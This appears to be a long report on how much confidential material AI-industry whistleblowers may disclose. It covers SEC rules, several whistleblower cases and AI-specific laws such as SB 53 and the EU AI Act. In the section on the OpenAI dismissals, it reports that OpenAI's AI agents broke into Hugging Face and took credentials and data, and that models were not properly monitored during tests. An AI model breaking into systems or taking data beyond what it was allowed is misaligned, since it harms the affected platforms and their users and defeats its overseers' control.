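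A whistleblower can show a regulator where to find evidence by providing pointers. These are details, such as a date, file name, test-run number or record-keeper, that identify what to demand without containing the material itself. Pointers can be valuable. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) describes a whistleblower who identified key witnesses and documents in an existing investigation, explained complicated transactions and helped staff prepare subpoenas and targeted requests. The SEC granted an award, although it had not yet collected any money to pay it. The report doesn't state whether the whistleblower also supplied documents, but the help it describes was mostly knowing where to look and what the records meant.

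A good tip can still fail if the regulator investigates it poorly. Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst, had no inside documents when he warned the SEC about Bernard Madoff's investment business. His long 2005 memo listed about thirty reasons to think it was a fraud, most of which an investigator could have checked. The SEC's inspector general later found that staff had never verified Madoff's supposed trades with an independent third party, which would have exposed the fraud. More material from Markopolos would probably not have helped.

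### When the regulator asks for everything

A whistleblower who starts with a short tip may have to disclose more later. Under Rule 21F-8(b), the SEC can require anyone seeking an award to provide "all additional information" in her possession that relates to the subject of her tip. Someone who doesn't want an award can ignore this requirement. But someone who copied ten thousand files and sent fifty may have to choose between handing over every related file and giving up a large award.

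The condition is in tension with minimum-disclosure rules like Canada's for officials who report internally. It is defensible because investigators need to see documents that weaken the accusation as well as those that support it. It also gives a whistleblower a reason to be careful about what she copies, because whatever she keeps may eventually reach the regulator.

### Privileged and criminally obtained material

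The SEC limits rewards for two kinds of material that other whistleblower laws also treat as special. Information from a communication covered by attorney-client privilege normally doesn't count towards an award, unless the rules on lawyers' conduct would allow its disclosure. Information that the whistleblower obtained in a way that an American court has found to be a crime doesn't count either. A breach of contract or an employer's accusation of theft is therefore not enough to disqualify the information.

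These exclusions concern money. They don't prohibit the SEC from using a document or determine whether an employer may punish the person who sent it. To be protected from retaliation, that person must meet separate conditions, including having performed a "lawful act" connected with the report. The rule doesn't define "lawful", so an employer could argue that copying files in breach of a confidentiality agreement is unlawful.

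The SEC also normally excludes people whose main duties are compliance or internal audit from awards. One exception applies if the person has a reasonable basis to believe that disclosure is "necessary" to prevent conduct likely to cause substantial financial injury to the company or its investors. Another applies once 120 days have passed since the person raised the matter with a supervisor or certain senior officers. The evaluator in the invented case tests models, so she is probably not excluded, but a colleague who audits whether the developer follows its own safety rules might be. The necessity test in the first exception affects whether such a colleague can earn an award, and the SEC sets no similar test for how many pages a whistleblower may send.

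### Rule 21F-17

SEC Rule 21F-17 prohibits anyone from impeding a person in any way from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible securities violation. This includes enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement against such communications. The rule makes an exception for agreements covering certain information obtained through the legal representation of a client.

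The SEC first enforced the rule in 2015, against the engineering company KBR. Witnesses in KBR's internal investigations had to sign statements warning that they could lose their jobs if they discussed the matter with outsiders without the legal department's approval. The SEC knew of nobody the wording had silenced but still considered it a violation, and KBR paid $130,000. In 2024 J.P. Morgan Securities paid $18 million over agreements that let clients answer the SEC's questions but did not let them contact it first. That July, whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate whether OpenAI's agreements with its staff broke the rule.

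SEC Rule 21F-17 protects communication and doesn't mention copying. A company can't threaten an employee for talking to the SEC, but it may still claim that she breached her contract by downloading the files. The rule is therefore most useful to someone who reports from memory and tells the SEC where to find the evidence. It also covers only possible securities violations. An AI developer that misleads its investors about a failed safety test may have committed one, but a dangerous model is not a securities violation in itself.

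### How many tips succeed

The SEC received about 27,000 whistleblower tips in fiscal 2025, around 12,000 of them from two people. It awarded more than $60 million to 48 people that year. *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026) reports 65 awards worth more than $158 million in fiscal 2026. WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) puts the SEC's enforcement actions for 2026 at 348, a further decline.

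Dividing awards by tips would give a misleading success rate, because years can pass between a tip and an award, and a useful tip earns no award if the sanctions are too small. But the numbers still show how strict triage has to be. The SEC also denied awards to 275 people in fiscal 2025. The common reasons it lists for denials include enforcement staff never receiving the information or not using it. Surplus material could make either outcome more likely by making the important page harder to find.

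Research on which tips lead to enforcement is limited, largely because outsiders can't see the rejected ones. *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call, Martin, Sharp and Wilde, 2018) combined American government records of employees' allegations with enforcement cases over false financial reporting. In cases involving a whistleblower, regulators began proceedings sooner, penalties were higher and executives received longer prison sentences. Whistleblowers may have caused some of these differences, but they may also be more likely to come forward about serious frauds.

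*Throw Out Your Assumptions About Whistleblowing* (Welch and Stubben, 2020) examined nearly two million reports made inside companies. Managers were about 48% more likely to substantiate a secondhand report than a firsthand one. This may be partly because people tend to report different problems firsthand, such as disputes with a manager, which are hard to prove. Regulators may also judge reports differently than managers do. Still, the finding is a reason not to dismiss someone who learned of a problem from colleagues and has no documents. The SEC doesn't dismiss such a person either, since its definition of independent knowledge includes what someone learns through conversations at work.

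None of this shows whether attaching documents makes a regulator more likely to act on a tip. Judging by how regulators work, one clear document probably helps and a thousand unsorted ones probably don't, but this is not a measured result.

### What a nuclear regulator asks for

Safety regulators often have less time to act than securities regulators, because securities fraud leaves a paper trail and a late investigation can still recover some of the money. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has run a formal programme for workers' safety concerns for decades. It defines an allegation as an assertion of impropriety or inadequacy in an activity it regulates, "the validity of which has not been established", so a worker can make one without proof.

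NRC staff ask the worker what the problem is, where and when it happened, who else knows about it, and which records or equipment would show it. A panel of managers, the Allegation Review Board, then decides what to do. The NRC may send inspectors, open an investigation into deliberate wrongdoing, or ask the plant's owner to look into the problem and report back. It generally avoids asking the owner if that could expose the worker. The NRC normally writes to the worker within about 30 days, restating the concerns so that the worker can correct mistakes.

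Pointers work particularly well at nuclear power plants because the NRC stations inspectors at every operating plant and gives them broad access. If a welder reports that someone falsified the inspection record for a certain pipe, an inspector can read the record and look at the pipe, so the welder has little need to copy anything. AI developers generally have no resident inspectors, so an AI regulator must usually rely on what the developer sends it. That makes a whistleblower's documents more important, especially if the developer might withhold or alter its own.

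Access is not enough, though. In the early 1990s George Galatis, an engineer, found that the Millstone nuclear plant in Connecticut was moving all its fuel into a storage pool during refuelling, in a way that its safety documents did not allow. NRC staff had known about the practice for years without stopping it. Like Markopolos, Galatis had given the regulator something it could easily check, but the agency acted firmly only after he joined a public petition in 1995 and *Time* magazine published his story the following year.

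### The channels for AI workers

The EU's AI Office opened a reporting tool in November 2025. According to the European Commission, people with a professional connection to AI providers the office oversees can use it to report harmful practices or violations of the AI Act. They can write anonymously in any EU language and attach supporting documents. A secure inbox lets them follow the report's progress and answer questions without giving their names.

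AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) emphasises that a person doesn't need definite proof to make a report. She can expect an acknowledgement within seven days and feedback within three months, or six in some cases. Three designated staff members receive the reports and need her consent before they share identifying information with third parties. AIWI, which advised on the channel's policies, considers these promises strong as written but can't confirm how they work in practice.

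The confidentiality promises concern the whistleblower's identity. They don't limit which company documents she may attach, so anyone protected by the EU Whistleblower Directive is still subject to its necessity test.

The tool also accepts reports from outside the EU. AIWI points out that an employee in California could use it, but without EU protection from retaliation. The American trade secret immunity wouldn't cover her report either, because it doesn't extend to disclosures to foreign officials. Even a written summary could reveal a trade secret, though a carefully written one can avoid this.

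In September 2026, New York Attorney General Letitia James asked AI workers for information about how companies develop AI products, including possible violations of state or federal law (FingerLakes1.com, *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices*, 2026). Any worker with relevant inside knowledge can use her office's secure portal and remain anonymous. The article mentions no rule on confidential documents, so a worker would be wise to describe them first and ask a lawyer before uploading any.

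New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will add a separate way for developers and members of the public to report serious safety incidents. According to IRMI, which publishes guidance on risk and insurance, the reporting mechanism must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. An employee could supply all of this from memory.

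California's SB 53 sets out the same four items for incident reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services. AIWI wrote in November 2025 that the state's Attorney General would also introduce an AI whistleblower channel. State law has long required the Attorney General to run a general whistleblower hotline, which takes calls about possible violations of state and federal law and refers them to the appropriate authority. A caller can describe the problem without sending any files.

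### Starting with little

A two-way inbox makes it much easier to disclose only what is needed, because the whistleblower can wait for questions. With a one-way form, she has to guess what will persuade a stranger and may never get a second chance, so she has good reason to include too much.

Suppose the evaluator works in the EU and writes to the AI Office. In her first message, which has no attachments, she names the model and the published safety report. She explains that the result of a biological test run in a particular week exceeded the developer's own limit, that the report omits this result, and that she saw it herself. She adds that a colleague may have found a fault and rerun the test. Disclosing this makes her more credible and gives the office something to check.

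An official might ask which team keeps the results and how the developer labels its test runs. The whistleblower replies with the run number. The office can then ask the developer for the results table and any record of a rerun, using its legal powers if necessary. If an official asks her for the table instead, she can defend herself much better against a later claim that she sent too much, because she can show that the regulator wanted it. A court might still disagree that the table was necessary, but it would be hard to call her belief unreasonable. She could not use this defense for the user chat logs if nobody asked for them.

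Waiting is also risky, because the developer could delete the table or another company could release a similar model while the office is still asking questions. But an official's request doesn't make it lawful for the whistleblower to collect whatever he asks for. Richard Boyle's case shows how exposed a whistleblower can be when gathering evidence. American officials have another reason for caution, because an employee's search at their request may legally count as a government search. The safest course is for the whistleblower to describe the material she knows about and let the regulator obtain it.

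A precise tip can also expose the whistleblower. If only four people knew the run number, the developer can narrow its suspects to those four when the office demands that run. The office can reduce this risk by demanding the results of every biological test on the model over several months. It would receive more material than it needs, but the material would come from the developer, which can hand over its own records without breaking a nondisclosure agreement.

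## What did technology-company whistleblowers hand over?

Frances Haugen and Peiter Zatko both gave American regulators extensive material. Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, copied about 22,000 pages of internal documents before she left in 2021. Zatko, Twitter's former head of security, sent a complaint of about 200 pages, including exhibits, in 2022. Whistleblower Aid, a legal group, represented both. As far as the public record shows, neither handed over source code.

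### Frances Haugen and Facebook

Haugen joined Facebook in 2019 to work on political misinformation. Many of the documents she later copied were on Workplace, the company's internal social network, where much of the staff could read research reports, presentations and colleagues' comments. She photographed the pages on her screen with her phone. Facebook called the documents stolen, although she had found most of them using her ordinary access.

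Haugen's material went to the press, the SEC and Congress. She gave documents to the *Wall Street Journal*, which began a series of articles based on them in September 2021. Her lawyers filed at least eight complaints with the SEC, accusing Facebook of misleading its investors. They also gave Congress redacted copies, with the names of many junior employees blacked out, and a group of news organisations then obtained those copies.

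Each SEC complaint compared what Facebook said in public with what its staff wrote internally, so a claim usually depended on a few passages. One complaint concerned human trafficking. In 2019, Apple threatened to remove Facebook's apps from its store after the BBC found people using them to sell domestic workers. Facebook staff wrote in an internal document that the company had known about the problem before the BBC and Apple raised it. That statement was better evidence of what the company knew than details of its detection software would have been.

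Another complaint concerned hate speech. Facebook often said its systems found more than 90% of the hate speech it removed before any user reported it. Haugen's lawyers quoted an internal estimate that the company acted on as little as 3% to 5% of the hate speech on the platform. Both figures could be true, because the first leaves out the hate speech Facebook never removed. The document was useful because someone reporting from memory could easily have confused the two measures.

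The best-known claim came from a single 2019 slide, which said that Instagram, owned by Facebook, made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such issues, and that for each of eleven other problems, more of the girls who had it said Instagram helped than said it hurt. It then published two of the slide decks with its own notes. The slide was still embarrassing, but readers needed the rest of the deck to interpret the figure.

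Some of the documents were fairly technical. They showed, for instance, that Facebook's ranking system had once given emoji reactions, including the angry one, five times the weight of a "like". An outsider given the ranking code might have spent weeks looking for what a memo could explain in a sentence.

Haugen testified to a Senate subcommittee in October 2021 and later to British and European lawmakers. State attorneys general announced an investigation of Instagram in November 2021, and 33 states sued Meta, Facebook's parent company, in federal court in 2023. The states had used their own legal powers to obtain Meta's records, so it is hard to say how much she contributed to their case.

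No court has decided whether Haugen took too much. Facebook told senators that it would not retaliate against her for speaking to them, and it did not sue her. American whistleblower law would have given her little protection for the copies she gave to the *Journal*, and she might have struggled to justify all 22,000 pages under a necessity test. Her best argument would have been that she was making many separate claims, several of which depended on what the company knew over several years.

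### Peiter Zatko and Twitter

Zatko, a well-known hacker called "Mudge", joined Twitter in late 2020, after teenagers took over the accounts of several famous people. The company fired him in January 2022. That July he sent his complaint to the SEC, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces companies' privacy promises to consumers. Congressional committees also received copies, and CNN and the *Washington Post* published the allegations in August.

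Peiter Zatko gave figures and descriptions of Twitter's security weaknesses. According to his complaint, about half of the company's 500,000 servers ran outdated software, roughly half of its employees had broad access to sensitive systems, and thousands of staff laptops held complete copies of the source code. The exhibits included an outside consultant's assessment of how Twitter handled disinformation. The published version did not include a working method for breaking in, but attackers could learn from it that Twitter was poorly defended.

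Zatko's most sensitive allegation was that the Indian government had forced Twitter to employ one of the government's agents. His complaint stated the claim briefly and said that the supporting information had gone to the Justice Department's national security division and the Senate Intelligence Committee, which can both handle secret material. This was a sensible division, because the complaint's other recipients learned that the evidence existed without receiving it.

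Twitter said it had fired Zatko for poor performance and called his account inaccurate. Shortly before he complained, it had paid him about $7 million in a settlement that restricted what he could say in public but allowed him to go to Congress and regulators. A lawyer for Elon Musk, who was then trying to get out of buying Twitter, told a Delaware court that Zatko had burned ten notebooks and deleted 100 computer files under that settlement. If so, he may have had less evidence to choose from when he complained.

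Senators questioned Zatko in September 2022. The Delaware judge let Musk add the allegations to his case but would not postpone the trial, and Musk bought the company in October. The FTC had already imposed a $150 million penalty on Twitter that May over its use of people's phone numbers, and it later examined whether the company was obeying the resulting order. By then Musk had dismissed much of the staff, which added to the agency's concerns.

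| | Haugen | Zatko |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | About 22,000 pages copied | About 200 pages sent, with exhibits |
| Technical depth | Research findings, staff discussions, some ranking weights | Counts of outdated servers, access rights, security failures |
| Redaction | Names blacked out in copies for Congress | Redacted version for Congress; some evidence sent separately |
| Recipients | SEC, Congress, the press | SEC, FTC, Justice Department, Congress |
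| Official outcome | Hearings; later state lawsuits | Hearing; FTC inquiry into compliance |

Zatko sent perhaps a hundredth of what Haugen copied, and his disclosure was more technical. Their jobs explain part of the difference. A head of security can describe the whole system and expect officials to believe him, while a product manager who says that executives ignored research needs to produce the research. The SEC has not publicly announced a case based on either person's complaints, so these two disclosures don't show which approach suits that agency better.

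### Two Meta cases from 2025

Attaullah Baig, a former head of security at Meta's WhatsApp, made allegations similar to Zatko's. He complained to the SEC in November 2024, lost his job in February 2025 and sued Meta that September. He alleges in the lawsuit that about 1,500 engineers had unrestricted access to user data and could copy it without leaving a trace, and that hackers were taking over more than 100,000 accounts a day. Like Zatko, he described the weaknesses without publishing the systems themselves. Meta replied that it had dismissed him for poor performance and noted that the Labor Department had rejected his retaliation complaint.

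In the same month, a group of current and former Meta employees working with Whistleblower Aid gave Congress thousands of pages about children's safety in virtual reality, including internal messages, presentations and memos. Two researchers from the group testified to a Senate subcommittee. They alleged that after Haugen's disclosures Meta's lawyers had screened or suppressed research on harm to children, and that staff were advised to involve lawyers in sensitive studies so that the results would be legally privileged.

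During an interview in Germany, a teenager told Meta researchers that adults had sexually propositioned his younger brother in virtual reality. Jason Sattizahn, one of the researchers, said that a manager had ordered the recording and written notes deleted. Meta said that any deletion would have been to comply with privacy laws on children's data. If the deletion happened as Sattizahn described, no one could have directed a regulator to the recording, and the researchers' recollections would have been the main evidence left. Anyone who had kept a copy would have held a child's private information, perhaps unlawfully.

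### The OpenAI dismissals

OpenAI fired safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang around the start of October 2026. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of a July attack in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wang was a program manager on the safety team. In this dispute, unlike the earlier ones, there is no known set of documents to examine, and the two sides disagree about whether anyone disclosed anything confidential.

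OpenAI said it fired the three researchers because they had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). OpenAI later told NPR that they had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group, Huo reported. An unnamed research leader wrote in an internal memo, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." But Forlini (2026) noted in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the company did not disclose its specific reasons or link the firings to the Hugging Face attack.

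The researchers published a four-page letter on 8 October disputing this. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to investigate the attack. He says a manager told him, without giving details or putting anything in writing, that the company was firing him over how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. METR declined to comment on the firings. Wang says OpenAI gave her access to the executive's email for recruiting, and that she asked the IT department to remove it once she no longer needed it. The three also deny leaking to *The Information*, a news website that had reported on concerns about monitoring OpenAI's Astra model.

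Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. ABC News reported that, according to the letter, he took care "to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them". He says he never shared the company's intellectual property. If that is right, he did roughly what a necessity test requires and still lost his job. OpenAI may have disagreed with him about which details were sensitive, but outsiders can't judge that without seeing what he removed and what he left in.

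*OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter that twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, sent to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 29 October. They asked him to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. They also asked what the three people OpenAI had fired had shared, with whom, and why sharing it was a fireable offence, and whether the company had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. They wanted answers by 13 November. Senator Grassley (2024) had earlier asked Altman similar questions about the company's nondisclosure agreements.

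OpenAI reportedly looked through the researchers' personal phones before firing them, according to Constantin. Their Signal messages with Ryan Greenblatt were set to delete automatically. Greenblatt then worked at Redwood Research, a safety organisation that investigated the Hugging Face attack alongside METR. Many people use disappearing messages routinely, so the setting doesn't show that anyone sent anything confidential. It may also have destroyed messages that could clear the researchers. An employee who expects to defend a disclosure later should keep an exact record of it.

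The lawmakers called the three "apparent whistleblowers" and wrote that OpenAI had fired them for sharing information with an outside safety group. That goes further than the evidence. Korbak clearly shared information with METR, because his job required it, but the public record doesn't show whether he or the others shared anything they weren't supposed to, or whether any of them was reporting wrongdoing to METR or Redwood.

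OpenAI has reasons to worry about leaks. On 13 October the Justice Department announced the arrest of an OpenAI engineer on a charge of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, found that anyone with access to the company's code could see technical details of many projects unrelated to their own. OpenAI said that it kept its model weights and much of its most sensitive work elsewhere, under strict controls. Wide access makes a company rely more on trusting its staff, and it lets an employee lawfully open far more than any safety report would need.

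### Did anyone need the code?

Most of these whistleblowers accused a company of hiding or ignoring something it knew. Emails are much better evidence of that than code, which is poor evidence because it shows what a system does but rarely what a manager knew. In September 2026 the *New York Times* reported on messages in which two OpenAI employees had warned top executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move quickly to release the models on time, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), which carried the report. The House Democrats' letter included the warnings a month later.

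Officials need more technical records when they want to know what a system did. In August, Greg Casar and dozens of other members of Congress asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their recent security lapses. According to the Office of Greg Casar (2026), he told OpenAI that its answer was insufficient and that it had "failed to release the logs". In his follow-up letter, he also asked what had happened to the credentials and data that the models took. Emails about release schedules would not contain that information. No employee had to leak the records, though, because the lawmakers asked the company for the logs, and METR and Redwood examined internal records with OpenAI's permission. This route is limited, since Casar did not get everything he asked for.

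These cases are also all famous, and an accusation is more likely to become famous if a senator can follow it without a software engineer. Other whistleblowers may have needed code to prove a subtle fault and got nowhere, or reported it quietly to a regulator who fixed it. It is also hard to judge from the outcomes whether disclosing fewer pages or including source code would have made a difference, because Haugen's documents came out when many politicians already wanted to regulate Facebook, and Zatko's complaint arrived in the middle of a $44 billion lawsuit.

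The evaluator's accusation in the invented example resembles Haugen's because it compares a published report with an internal result. The evaluator could support it in the same way, with the dated results table and the emails about the release. But if the developer answers that the test was faulty, those documents may not settle the dispute, and someone would have to look at the transcripts and perhaps run the evaluation code.

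## How do AI-specific whistleblower laws treat confidential material?

Legislators wrote most of the rules discussed so far for banks, insurers and government offices. California and the EU now have AI-specific whistleblower rules, and Congress has a bill. These rules cover in detail who may report a danger and to whom, but apart from the EU's, they contain almost nothing about how much technical material a person may take or send.

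### California's SB 53

SB 53 took effect at the start of 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) protects a "covered employee", meaning one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Those incidents include deaths caused by a stolen or uncontrolled model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that materializes. The evaluator in the invented example measures whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, so she should qualify. An engineer who only runs the database that holds her results probably doesn't. He would need California's general whistleblower law, Labor Code section 1102.5, which protects reports of any legal violation, including violations of SB 53, but not reports of a danger that breaks no law.

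An earlier draft of California's AI law also covered contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers, a scope the Institute for Law & AI thought close to ideal. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility. The enacted section does not cover outside testers who work on contract.

A covered employee may report a violation of SB 53's transparency rules, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful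 human oversight, or escaping control. The Institute for Law & AI objected to similar wording in the draft. It gave the example of a company whose model gives terrorists excellent advice on conventional explosives, and which lies about the test results. An employee who reported this would probably have had no protection under the draft, and the enacted definition has much the same gap.

SB 53 has no necessity test. The employee needs "reasonable cause to believe that the information discloses" the danger or violation. A second document that shows the same problem should therefore pass, even if the first would have been enough. Material that shows nothing about the problem, such as the user chat logs in the invented example, would probably fail. The Act doesn't settle whether one irrelevant file affects protection for the rest of a report. The test concerns information, which suggests a court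 should consider each item separately, and the Act directs courts to interpret it liberally.

SB 53 mentions trade secrets in four places, none of which limits what an employee may disclose. One provision lets developers redact the documents they publish, and the other three restrict officials. The Attorney General must "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity or national security before passing an employee's report to the Legislature, the Governor or another agency. State officials must leave anything that would compromise those interests out of the annual summaries they publish. The Act exempts employees' reports from California's public records law, so a competitor can't obtain the evaluator's results table through a records request. Peter Menell used the same reasoning for the federal trade secret immunity.

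The Act's rules for storing reports are less thorough. It requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to give only staff with a specific need to know access to reports about developers' internal use of their models. It sets no matching duty for the Attorney General, who receives the employees' reports. If anything, the employees' reports need the restriction more, since an employee is more likely than a company to send raw test output.

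### Contracts and copying under SB 53

SB 53 outlaws any "rule, regulation, policy, or contract" that prevents protected disclosures by covered employees. The Institute for Law & AI had warned that the draft, which listed only rules, regulations and policies, probably wouldn't reach a nondisclosure agreement with an individual employee. The enacted text covers such agreements because it includes contracts.

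It is harder to tell whether a ban on downloading files "prevents" disclosure. The developer would argue that the evaluator can still tell the Attorney General everything she remembers. The evaluator would answer that the ban prevents her from disclosing the table itself. SB 53 doesn't mention copying, so a court would have to decide which reading is right.

The burden of proof would help her. If she shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway for "legitimate, independent reasons". The developer might be able to prove this if it had always fired people for downloading evaluation data, but it would struggle if it had never enforced the rule before.

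SB 53 also doesn't grant immunity from a trade secret claim. The federal immunity covers an employee who suspects a violation of law, but SB 53 also protects reports of catastrophic dangers that break no law. A covered employee who reports such a danger is protected against dismissal but has no express protection against a trade secret lawsuit. If sued, she could reasonably argue that the lawsuit is itself retaliation, which SB 53 forbids but doesn't define.

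The internal channel avoids most of these problems. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must let covered employees report anonymously inside the company and must send the employee who reported monthly updates on its investigation. Officers and directors see the reports every quarter, except those accused of wrongdoing in them. A good-faith belief is enough to make a report, and the Act doesn't restrict attachments. The evaluator could refer to the full transcripts in an internal report without any of their contents leaving the company, though she would be warning the people who may have decided to leave the test out.

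*SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* (Ganz and Koch) argues that the protections fall short as written, but that the state could make up for much of this through how it interprets them. Guidance on attachments would be a good place to start, because the Act doesn't say what a covered employee may attach to a report.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's early drafts went further than California's law. *A. 6453*, the RAISE Act as introduced, would have barred developers from retaliating against an employee who reported a serious risk to the developer or the state Attorney General, whether or not the developer was breaking the law. It covered contractors, unpaid advisers and corporate officers. It set no limit on how much material employees could disclose and had no trade secret exception for them. It also protected "threatening to disclose", so an evaluator could have told her manager that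 she would go to the Attorney General unless the company reran the test. An amended Senate version, S. 6953-A, kept the section.

The final text, the New York State Legislature's *S. 8828*, has nothing like it. The bill copies much of SB 53, including the developer's right to redact trade secrets, but leaves out the part on employees. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

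Most employees lost less protection than it appears, because the RAISE Act preserves rights under existing law and New York's general whistleblower law is fairly strong. According to CNYBJ, a New York business publication, that law protects an employee who reasonably believes that there is a violation of law or a substantial and specific danger, whether or not reporting it is part of her job. She doesn't have to believe that fifty people could die. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes California's general law as narrower than New York's. The unpaid advisers named in the draft are more likely to have lost protection.

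Confidentiality under the RAISE Act depends on what a person reports. Anyone can report a critical safety incident to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, and the Act exempts incident reports from the state's public records law. The office may consider trade secrets before forwarding a report, but unlike California's officials, it doesn't have to. The evaluator's concern about the missing test isn't an incident, because nobody has been harmed and the model hasn't deceived its developer. If she wrote to the New York Attorney General about it, the Act's exemption wouldn't cover her letter, though another exemption might.

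### The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S. 1792) in 2025 with bipartisan support, and the House has a companion bill, H.R. 3460. The Act was still a bill in July 2026, when Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues proposed amendments to it in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* on behalf of AIWI and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, a think tank.

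The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors. They could report to the Attorney General, a regulator, a law enforcement agency, any member or committee of Congress, or someone inside the company with authority over them or the power to investigate. It covers three subjects:

1. violations of federal law connected with AI;
2. a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security;
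3. security weaknesses that could let a foreign state or someone else steal model weights or other technical secrets.

In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, written for the Institute for Law & AI, Bullock and Arnold (2025) address the concern that a disgruntled employee could use such a law to give secrets to a competitor. They say the bill guards against this by limiting who can receive a protected report, so someone who reports a danger to the press or a watchdog group would not be protected. Neither they nor Gitau and colleagues describe any limit on how much a person may send to eligible recipients.

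Under the bill, an employee's rights "may not be waived or altered by any contract", so an employer couldn't enforce a nondisclosure agreement against someone who had made a protected disclosure. Gitau and colleagues object that this helps only people who have already come forward, because an employee who believes a frightening agreement will stay silent even if no court would enforce it. They want Congress to ban such agreements outright, as the SEC does with Rule 21F-17. California's SB 53 already bans developers from entering into them, at least with covered employees.

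### "Failure to appropriately respond"

The most disputed words in the bill are in the second subject, which covers a danger only if the employer has also failed "to appropriately respond" to it. Gitau and colleagues say that no other federal whistleblower law has this requirement. The bill doesn't define an appropriate response, so courts might need years to work it out. Until then, an employer could cite almost any response, however cosmetic, to argue that the whistleblower wasn't protected. Gitau and colleagues recommend deleting the phrase, which would leave wording close to that of the statute protecting federal employees.

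They may overstate the burden when they write that a whistleblower would have to establish both the danger and the poor response. By their own account, the bill requires employees only to have a reasonable belief, so an honest and sensible mistake about the response should not disqualify them. But they are right that the phrase does little good. A company loses very little if an employee tells an official about a danger that it has already fixed. This weakens one possible defense of the phrase, which is that safety tests are supposed to find dangers and a company that finds and fixes one has done nothing wrong.

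The phrase would also give a careful person a reason to take more material, even though it seems to narrow the bill. Under SB 53, the dated results table may be enough to show the danger. Under the federal bill, the evaluator would also want to show what managers did after they saw the table, using the emails about the release decision and perhaps records of any new safeguards. These documents are the most likely to contain legal advice, and she is less likely to have come across them in her ordinary work.

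The bill also covers only violations of federal law, so a breach of SB 53 wouldn't count, and reports to a state attorney general wouldn't qualify either. If the evaluator wanted federal protection, she would have to describe the missing test as a badly handled danger and report it to a federal official or Congress. Gitau and colleagues would extend the bill to cover violations of AI-related state laws and reports to state officials.

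The proposed wording would also cover people who test models for independent organisations. The bill leaves these researchers out because they often work under a partnership with the developer, not as its employees or contractors. The new wording would include anyone with access to a non-public system under a written agreement with its developer. That agreement would often contain the confidentiality terms that the bill overrides.

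### The EU AI Act

The EU protects AI whistleblowers through its general Whistleblower Directive rather than a separate law. Article 87 of the AI Act applies the Directive to reports of breaches of the Act, starting on 2 August 2026 under the Act's timetable. A person who reports an AI developer therefore faces the Directive's necessity test and has the immunities that come with it. Article 87 covers breaches, not dangers as such, but this limit matters less than it would in the United States because the Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. An employee who finds a serious danger that her company is ignoring can often describe it as a breach.

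Article 78 requires the authorities to protect trade secrets, including source code, and to keep the material they receive secure. They may request only data that is "strictly necessary" for assessing risk and exercising their powers, and must delete it when they no longer need it. So the EU applies a minimum-necessary rule to the regulator as well as to the whistleblower. The limit on requests doesn't cover unsolicited material, but the duties to protect and delete it should still apply.

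| Law | Who may report | Subject | Recipient | Necessity limit | Trade secret clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Catastrophic danger, or a breach of SB 53 | State Attorney General, federal authorities, managers, certain colleagues | None | None for employees; officials must consider secrets before passing reports on |
| RAISE Act, as introduced | Employees, contractors, unpaid advisers, officers | Serious risk, even if lawful | Developer, state Attorney General | None | None for employees |
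| RAISE Act, final | Any member of the public, with no special protection for employees | Critical safety incidents | Office in the Department of Financial Services | None | None for people who report; officials may consider secrets |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Current and former employees, independent contractors | Federal violations, badly handled dangers, security weaknesses | Federal officials, Congress, people inside the company | None identified | None identified; limited recipients serve instead |
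| EU AI Act with the Whistleblower Directive | People who learn of a breach through work | Breaches of the AI Act | Employer, competent authority, and the public in some cases | Reasonable belief that the disclosure was necessary | Reports may contain secrets if they meet the Directive's conditions; authorities must protect them |
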